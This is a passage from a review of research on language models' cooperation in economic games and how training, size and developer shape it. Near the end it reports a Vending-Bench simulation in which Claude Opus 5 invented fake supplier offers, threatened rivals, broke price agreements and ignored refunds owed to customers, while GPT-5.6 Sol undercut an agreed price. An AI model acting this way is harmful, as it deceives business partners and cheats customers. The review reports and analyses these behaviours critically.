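Liu and colleagues also gave the models single decisions with no history and no mention of future rounds. In these decisions, the models sometimes cooperated more after preference or reward training, the last stage, than after supervised fine-tuning, the stage before it. The table gives the change in cooperation rate from the earlier stage to the later one, in percentage points.

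| | Single decision | Repeated game, 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | +9 | −1 |
| **Shared resource** | +3 | −7 |
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | +3 | −7 |
| **Assurance** | +2 | +2 |
| **Donation** | −2 | −4 |
| **Trust** | −4 | 0 |

The public goods result is the best evidence in this experiment that preference training makes models more generous, because contributing always lowers the player's own payoff when there are no later rounds. It is also the only single-decision difference that is large compared with the variation between lines. In the shared-resource game, for example, the average difference is 3 points but the standard deviation across the seven lines is 22. Even the public goods difference disappeared in repeated play, so researchers who study only single decisions could reach a different conclusion about preference training from those who study long games.

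In another test, the researchers gave the models scripted histories, told them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another, and asked for one choice. Averaged over all three training stages, cooperation in the donation game was 61% in the last round and 64% when the game would probably continue. In the public goods game, the rates were 74% and 73%. These rates are not directly comparable with those from repeated play, because many of the scripted histories showed cooperative partners and the prompts didn't ask for a rationale. But the small differences suggest that many of the models paid little attention to whether the game would continue, so their last-round cooperation is weak evidence of generosity.

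In the last round of the public goods game, showing the fine-tuned models records from earlier games still lowered their contributions, by an average of 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and 12 after the last stage of fine-tuning. The size of the effect varied greatly between model lines. Since there were no later rounds to influence, the models may have been reciprocating the earlier behaviour or copying it.

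### Further reward training

Nvidia published several intermediate versions of Nemotron-Cascade, which it built from the Qwen3 base model. Liu and colleagues used them to track one model through five successive stages of reward training. The table shows average cooperation over the same six games.

| Training completed | Single decisions | Repeated game, 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 58% | 54% |
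| **Supervised fine-tuning** | 39% | 46% |
| **Human feedback** | 51% | 39% |
| **Following instructions** | 66% | 56% |
| **Mathematics** | 63% | 58% |
| **Programming** | 60% | 56% |
| **Software repair** | 60% | 54% |

Byrnes's argument might lead one to expect reward training on problem-solving to erode cooperation, which would make the cooperation rates fall over the last three rows. They fell by about 6 points in single decisions and hardly at all in repeated play. The largest increase in repeated play came from training the model to obey explicit constraints on its responses, which has no obvious connection to how it treats other players, so changes in cooperation can be side effects of training for something else.

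The DeepSeekMath line changed in the opposite direction, with its public goods contributions in repeated play falling from 36% to 4% after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Because only one model line shows each result, the effect of this kind of training remains uncertain. The Nemotron averages also include the assurance game and the volunteer's dilemma, where a self-interested player may want to cooperate, so the averages don't measure generosity alone.

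These results may not hold for frontier systems. Small models may fail to follow the game in ways that larger ones don't, and developers of commercial models use different data and rewards. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in nearly every situation that Pal and colleagues described to it, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell when that tendency appeared because they don't have access to the model's earlier training stages.

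### Resemblance to human players

Fine-tuning could also change how closely models resemble people. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart compared 120 pairs of base and fine-tuned models on 10,050 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated two-player games. For each decision, they gave each model the rules and the history up to that point and measured the probability it assigned to each option. They then calculated how closely these probabilities correlated with people's choices.

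Base models predicted people's choices better than fine-tuned models did in 213 of the 235 comparisons that passed the researchers' quality checks. Fine-tuned models did better when there were no earlier rounds to draw on, both in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games and in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games. Their one-shot predictions also correlated more strongly with Nash equilibrium, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models.

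Shapira and colleagues think that fine-tuning shifts models towards behaviour that people approve of and away from retaliation and bluffing, which are common in longer games. They base part of this explanation on the mathematics of reward training with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best outcome of such training satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

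where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose a model gives a forgiving reply 60% of the time and a retaliatory one 40% of the time. If the forgiving reply earns a reward that is higher by 2β, its odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability becomes 92%. A modest tendency in the base model can therefore become almost fixed.

The mechanism is plausible, but a correlation doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the models more cooperative. A model that cooperated 20 percentage points more often than humans in every situation could still correlate perfectly with human choices. The explanation also fits poorly with *COOPSHIFT*, which found that fine-tuned models became less cooperative when they saw longer histories. If preference training mainly suppressed retaliation, their cooperation should have fallen less.

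In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison. They collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments and measured the probability that models assigned to each response. Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their fine-tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-trained models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

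The gap grew over successive generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Greater predictability can't fully explain the gap, because the models' most likely answer matched people less often than before fine-tuning. It would have matched just as often if fine-tuning had only made the models choose the most common human response more consistently.

This evidence is weaker for strategic games. Binz and colleagues found some loss of human-likeness in every domain they examined, including economic games, but the largest losses were in reasoning and language tasks. Their data also include repeated and one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent. A model that resembles people less could also be either more generous or more selfish than they are.

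Fine-tuning doesn't have to make models less human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had fine-tuned on human choices from earlier experiments. Even on tasks that weren't in its training data, it predicted people's choices better than it had before fine-tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. The effect of fine-tuning depends on the examples or rewards used.

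### Training selfish and moral players

Researchers can also train a disposition deliberately and see whether it carries over to other games. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes two versions of GPT-4o, one fine-tuned on examples of self-interested play and the other on examples of moral play. The examples came only from prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first.

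In four such dilemmas with different payoffs, the self-interested version never cooperated as second mover, even after the first mover had cooperated. The moral version always returned cooperation in three of them, but only 32% of the time in the fourth. That was the only dilemma in which the players earned less in total when both cooperated (90 points) than when one exploited the other (100 points).

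Training the self-interested version on one kind of game made it only partly selfish in trust games. As the receiver, it returned money 55% of the time, although a purely self-interested player never would. As expected, the moral version returned money more often, 88% of the time.

The self-interested version also played poorly as first mover in the dilemmas. It always cooperated, although it expected the second mover to cooperate about half the time whatever it did. Given those beliefs, defecting in one of the games would earn it about 52 points on average, and cooperating about 32. The fine-tuning examples had apparently taught it to defect as second mover but not how to choose the best opening move.

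Cooperation learned in one game can also carry over to another. In *The Memory Curse*, training Mistral-7B on a public goods game also made it cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But the two games have nearly the same structure, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave in bargaining or when it could gain by lying.

Other researchers have fine-tuned models with rewards instead of examples. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning made models favour utilitarian or duty-based choices in moral dilemmas that weren't part of the training, but it worked less well for virtue ethics. These were written dilemmas, so the models didn't have to give up any of their own payoff. *MoralReason* also discusses a 2024 experiment by Tennant and colleagues that rewarded models for moral behaviour in games. The effect carried over to similar games, but it is unclear how much further it would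 extend.

Rewarding a model for its own payoff does not reliably make it a tougher player, as Bergemann and colleagues found in their negotiation experiments.

A disposition that a model learns through deliberate training in one game can affect its play in another, so trained dispositions are a plausible explanation for how some commercial models play. This doesn't show that ordinary preference training creates such dispositions. A cooperative disposition can also put the model's user at a disadvantage. According to *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), earlier studies found that moral training can encourage cooperation but may also make models easier for self-interested players to exploit.

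## Comparisons across model sizes, developers and generations

If models depart from equilibrium only because they reason poorly, stronger models should play closer to the self-interested prediction, whichever company builds them. Researchers often call such a trend an effect of scaling, but "scaling" can mean more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more reward training on reasoning problems, or just a later release with new data and methods. A newer model usually differs from an older one in all of these ways.

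### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models had similar scores for coordination and strategic depth, but their cooperation rates differed. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation divided by the mean. Affonso gives this figure for coordination and strategic depth, and the figure for cooperation is calculated from his published rates.

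| | Lowest model | Highest model | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordination** | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| **Strategic depth** | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| **Cooperation** | 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) | 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.52 |

The cooperation rates pool ten games, although the paper sometimes presents them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four are prisoner's dilemmas and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource, a shared restaurant bill, and a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Going to the bar can be the best choice for everyone who goes, so the prediction for self-interested players across all ten games isn't simply zero cooperation.

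Affonso concludes that the models share a general strategic competence and differ in how they treat others. The similar scores are weaker evidence of competence than they seem. The coordination score counts how often two players' choices match, but it includes matching pennies, where one player wants them not to match. One of the five strategic depth games also has the wrong benchmark. In his version of the money-request game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 dollars, and only the lower request is paid if the two total more than 20, which they always do. Affonso gives 15 each as the equilibrium, but either player would then gain by asking for 14. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is 11 each.

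Even if the scores are sound, they vary too little for the survey to show how cooperation changes as competence grows. Affonso found no clear difference in competence between the cheapest models and others that cost thirty times as much per game. The survey can still show that models with similar scores cooperate at very different rates, which weak reasoning alone would not explain.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

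OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish parameter counts for these models, so names such as Nano, Flash and Haiku are only a rough guide to size. The table gives cooperation rates for the three developers with the most models.

| | Smaller models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
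| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

Newer models do not always cooperate less than older ones. Affonso points out that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% from older to newer OpenAI models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models.

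The OpenAI figure reflects a change in size as well as generation, because it starts with a Mini model and ends with a Nano one. Cooperation still fell among the Mini models alone, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3%. But among OpenAI's frontier models, GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, while GPT-5.4 cooperated almost as much as GPT-4.1. Google's rise didn't continue, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

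The starting point of Google's rise in cooperation also depends on the test. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in only 8.3% of Affonso's decisions but in 96% of the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that Li and Shirado gave it. Their prompts differed from Affonso's in the option labels and in the information about later rounds. If the baseline had come from Li and Shirado's prompt, Google's trend could have been a decline.

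In models where Affonso could switch explicit reasoning on and off, it made almost no difference to how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it.

### Three ways of playing the last round

The prompts stated how many rounds each game would last, so last-round play in the prisoner's dilemmas is a clear test of self-interest. Affonso describes three patterns, represented by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano.

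| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 last rounds (57%), almost the same rate as in round nine. Across all rounds, it cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If about 59% of its partners cooperated in round nine, these rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round ten. Opus 4.6 therefore seems to have played the last round like any other, usually copying its partner's previous move.

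Affonso thinks Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but a model that doesn't take into account that the game is about to end would make the same choices. Misreading the payoffs is a less likely cause, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, given how it played in de Melo and colleagues' control game.

Google's newer models cooperated more than Gemini 2.0 Flash overall, but the two Gemini 3 Pro versions defected every time in round ten, the last round. This sudden drop fits the reputation model of self-interested cooperation, so a rising cooperation rate doesn't always mean that models are becoming less self-interested. GPT-4.1 played in nearly the same way, although it is older and not a reasoning model, so last-round defection isn't limited to the newest models.

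A newer model can depart further from game-theoretic predictions than its predecessor. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have almost equal overall cooperation rates, but last-round cooperation rose from 32% in Sonnet 4.5 to 59% in Sonnet 4.6. With about 90 games per model, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Reciprocity and the choice of partners

Affonso also classified the models by how they responded to their partner's previous move. The first three columns of the table come from his results. The fourth follows from his counts of how often each model's partners cooperated. The fifth is an estimate of how often each model would cooperate with partners who cooperated half the time.

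| | Overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Partners' cooperation | Estimate with equal partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 72% | 93% | 4% | 72% | 49% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 57% | 84% | 0% | 62% | 42% |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 50% | 67% | 18% | 56% | 43% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 48% | 65% | 5% | 66% | 35% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 40% | 69% | 5% | 50% | 37% |
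| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 20% | 14% | 22% | 37% | 18% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 2% | 1% | 31% | 2% |

Affonso calls most Claude models strict reciprocators, the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and GPT-5 Nano an unconditional defector. The distinction between the first two groups is slight. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, which is no real difference. But Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after defections much less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and each rate is based on about 2,000 defections.

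In Affonso's experiments, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, which makes no strategic sense. Affonso suggests that training may have caused this. The wording of his prompts is at least as likely a cause, because Pal and colleagues used different prompts and found that the same model always continued cooperating after mutual cooperation.

The fourth column matters because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed programs, with five games per combination. The nine frontier models played only the programs, once each. Many of these programs cooperate with partners that cooperate, while the sixteen models often met partners that almost always defect. With equal partners, the estimated gap between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 shrinks from 32 percentage points to 12,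 and GPT-4o Mini's lead over GPT-5.4 grows.

This estimate is rough because it leaves out the first round, in which Opus 4.6 always cooperated, and because a model that reciprocates prompts some of its partners' cooperation. It still suggests that much of the frontier models' apparent advantage comes from which partners they played. The mix of games also differed. Prisoner's dilemmas had 13 fixed opponents and public goods games only a few, so the dilemmas have more weight in the frontier models' averages. The trends among OpenAI's small models and Google's Flash models are more reliable, since all of those models were in the larger design.

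### How much the developer explains

Affonso calls a model's developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, ahead of size, reasoning and generation. The supplementary table he cites gives averages for each developer but doesn't compare the developer's effect with those of the other factors.

In his published rates, differences between the seven developers account for about 40% of the variance in cooperation across the 25 models. A random split into seven groups would account for about 25%. Separating the nine frontier models from the other sixteen accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for a random split into two groups. Whether a model is in the frontier group therefore predicts its cooperation nearly as well as its developer does, with two groups instead of seven. The frontier split reflects both a real difference between the models and a difference in their opponents, so it doesn't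 show that size is the cause.

The models' written explanations provide some evidence of a developer's influence. Affonso compared the vocabulary of 41,520 explanations and found that Anthropic's Claude models of different sizes and generations explain their choices in similar words and often refer to fairness and mutual benefit. OpenAI's models didn't resemble each other in this way. With Anthropic's models excluded, explanations from the same developer were no more alike than explanations from different developers.

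Affonso suggests that this consistency may come from Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, but he acknowledges that his data can't identify the cause. Haiku cooperated far less than the larger Claude models, even though Anthropic presumably trains it by similar methods.

The size of the dataset is also uncertain. Affonso reports 51,906 games, which matches the sum of the counts for individual models, but the two designs he describes have 54,560 and about 3,300 games, or roughly 57,900 together. If the larger design was complete, its models should have played equal numbers of games, but their counts range from 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the missing games involved particular partners, some models' averages would shift, though this could hardly produce the gap between 1.5% and 71.5%.

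How often a model cooperates is also a poor guide to how it bargains, and a single scale from selfish to generous doesn't describe these models well. Models with high cooperation rates did not demand less in Affonso's bargaining games, and Llama 3.3 70B had one of the higher trust scores despite its low cooperation rate. Opus 4.5 bargained harder than Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Project Deal but cooperated more in Affonso's games.

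### Parameter count within one family

To isolate the effect of size, researchers need models from the same family and release that differ mainly in number of parameters. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested four Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning mode switched off. The models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a ten-round public goods game in which each of four players received 0.4 points for every point the group contributed.

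| | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation** | 0% | 100% | 85% | 95% |
| **Public goods, contribution in round 1** | 100% | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| **Public goods, contribution in round 10** | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |

As these models get larger, they defect less in the dilemma and more in the public goods game. The smallest never cooperated in the dilemma but gave everything in the public goods game, while the largest did nearly the opposite. Since the two games pose much the same conflict, neither a stable concern for others nor consistent self-interest explains the results in both.

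Contributions did not change consistently with model size across Qwen releases. Final contributions rose from 48% in the 7B version of Qwen2.5 to 79% in the 14B version, but fell with size in Qwen3. Play also differed greatly between releases at similar sizes. Among models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, cooperation in the dilemma rose from 7% in Qwen1.5 to 100% in both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

Small changes to the prompt affected cooperation as much as changes in model size did. Listing the two actions in the opposite order cut the 14B model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, and asking the 8B model to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points. A slightly different prompt could therefore have produced a very different relationship between size and cooperation across the same four models.

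Bin Tareaf tested strategic competence separately, using a modified ultimatum game in which the responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer and so should have rejected anything lower. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points. The 14B model rejected offers only up to about a third of the total, and the 32B model did slightly worse. Only a 7B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 set its threshold correctly, and it was also the only model with reasoning training. On this task, reasoning training mattered more than having four times as many parameters. The 7B model still cooperated in 73% of its decisions in the dilemma, although that average comes from only 11 runs that varied widely.

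Small models from other developers also differ from each other and from people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners were shuffled, as would be expected if the prospect of future rewards encourages cooperation. Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

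### A tournament of more than 100 models

In a much larger comparison, described in the forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, more than 100 models played about 10,000 repeated games against each other. Larger models defected less than smaller ones in the same series. This is the opposite of what we would expect if scaling simply erased cooperation, and it matches the difference between Haiku and the larger Claude models in Affonso's survey.

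Defecting less often can be good strategy when partners retaliate, so the post doesn't show that larger models are kinder. The correlation between a model's defection rate and its win rate was below 0.5. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked in the top 15 with a high cooperation rate, often persuading its opponents to settle for a draw. The post is informal and has not been peer reviewed.

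Familiar wording could also explain some of the pattern. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, the larger Llama-3 model cooperated more than the smaller one when the game was named but less when the labels were neutral. A tournament that uses only one set of labels can't distinguish a greater willingness to cooperate from a stronger response to those labels.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models, each in groups of ten copies, on a task where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3-mini achieved 50% of the best possible result, but the more capable o3 managed only 17%. Across the eight models, performance had a correlation of 0.16 with Chatbot Arena ratings, a general measure of capability based on people's votes for the better of two replies. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.8, so the experiment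 can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction. The gap between o3-mini and o3 does show that a more capable model can cooperate less even when it gains nothing by withholding help.

### Recent models under different tests

The best evidence that recent models cooperate less comes from the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, where the newer models almost always defected and the older GPT-4o did not. The newer models include large and small ones from four developers, so the decline seems general across later releases.

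Yet two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were among the more cooperative models in Affonso's survey. Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points in a single round, whereas most of Affonso's games had ten rounds. Recent models may therefore have become better at following the stated goal and the incentives, rather than less willing to cooperate in general. Results from de Melo and colleagues are consistent with this, since the newer models they tested cooperated about as much overall as the older ones but depended much more on the partner's behaviour. Han and colleagues conclude from their experiments with payoff sizes and languages that cooperation rates are not fixed traits of a model.

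Descriptions of a developer's style can also go out of date quickly. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* summarises the Oxford and King's College London tournaments, where Google's models played ruthlessly and OpenAI's cooperated to their own detriment. But among the small models in Affonso's survey, the newest from Google cooperated far more than the newest from OpenAI.

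OpenAI's small models may since have changed again. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulates populations in which more successful strategies spread. With GPT-5.4 Mini, up to 70% of runs under one prompting method ended in a cooperative equilibrium, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash produced aggressive equilibria in up to 77% of runs that started from a biased population. The paper reports that outcomes correlated most strongly with the developer. But it tested only four new models, two from Google and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can't show whether the Anthropic and OpenAI results reflect the developer or the individual model.

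### Models released since mid-2026

*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 on a set of trades. In one, the model could accept its own discontinuation so that another AI system would receive 10,000 extra credits. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes accepted, but less than half the time in most conditions. It accepted at high rates when the other system was a continuation of itself or had different weights (parameters) but similar capabilities.

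The researchers conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol combines concern for others with instrumental motives. A model motivated only by credits for itself or by its own survival would have no reason to accept this trade. But a model that places no value on continuing gives up nothing by accepting, so the choice is weaker evidence of generosity than handing over its own points would be. GPT-5.6 Sol's cooperation with copies also didn't appear to result from its ability to predict their choices, even though that ability would have been especially useful in the experiment. Za and colleagues found that earlier frontier models, by contrast, cooperated whenever they expected their partner's choice to match their own.

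Newer models have more opportunities to make and break agreements in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive vending-machine simulation. Inc. Russia reports on a series with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50 a bottle. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14. This lowered its profit per bottle from 65 cents to 64 but won customers from its rivals, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the price, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for a penalty.

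Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price agreement in all six runs. It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It also invented cheaper offers from rival suppliers to get discounts and threatened competitors with price wars. In the single-player version, it earned a record average balance of $11,182. It never lied directly to customers in that version, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed them.

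This looks very different from the cooperative behavior of the Claude models in Affonso's survey. However, the counts of broken agreements don't show how often a model is dishonest, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Breaking a price agreement also helps customers, even though it betrays the other sellers. Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged that the models had identified the setting as a simulation and that the results are too anecdotal to rank the models confidently.

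The change of task could explain the contrast just as well as the change of model. Opus 4.6 chose between two neutral letters and had no stated goal of running a profitable business, while Opus 5 had a balance to increase and rivals to negotiate with. Running both models in both settings would show whether the newer one is less cooperative.
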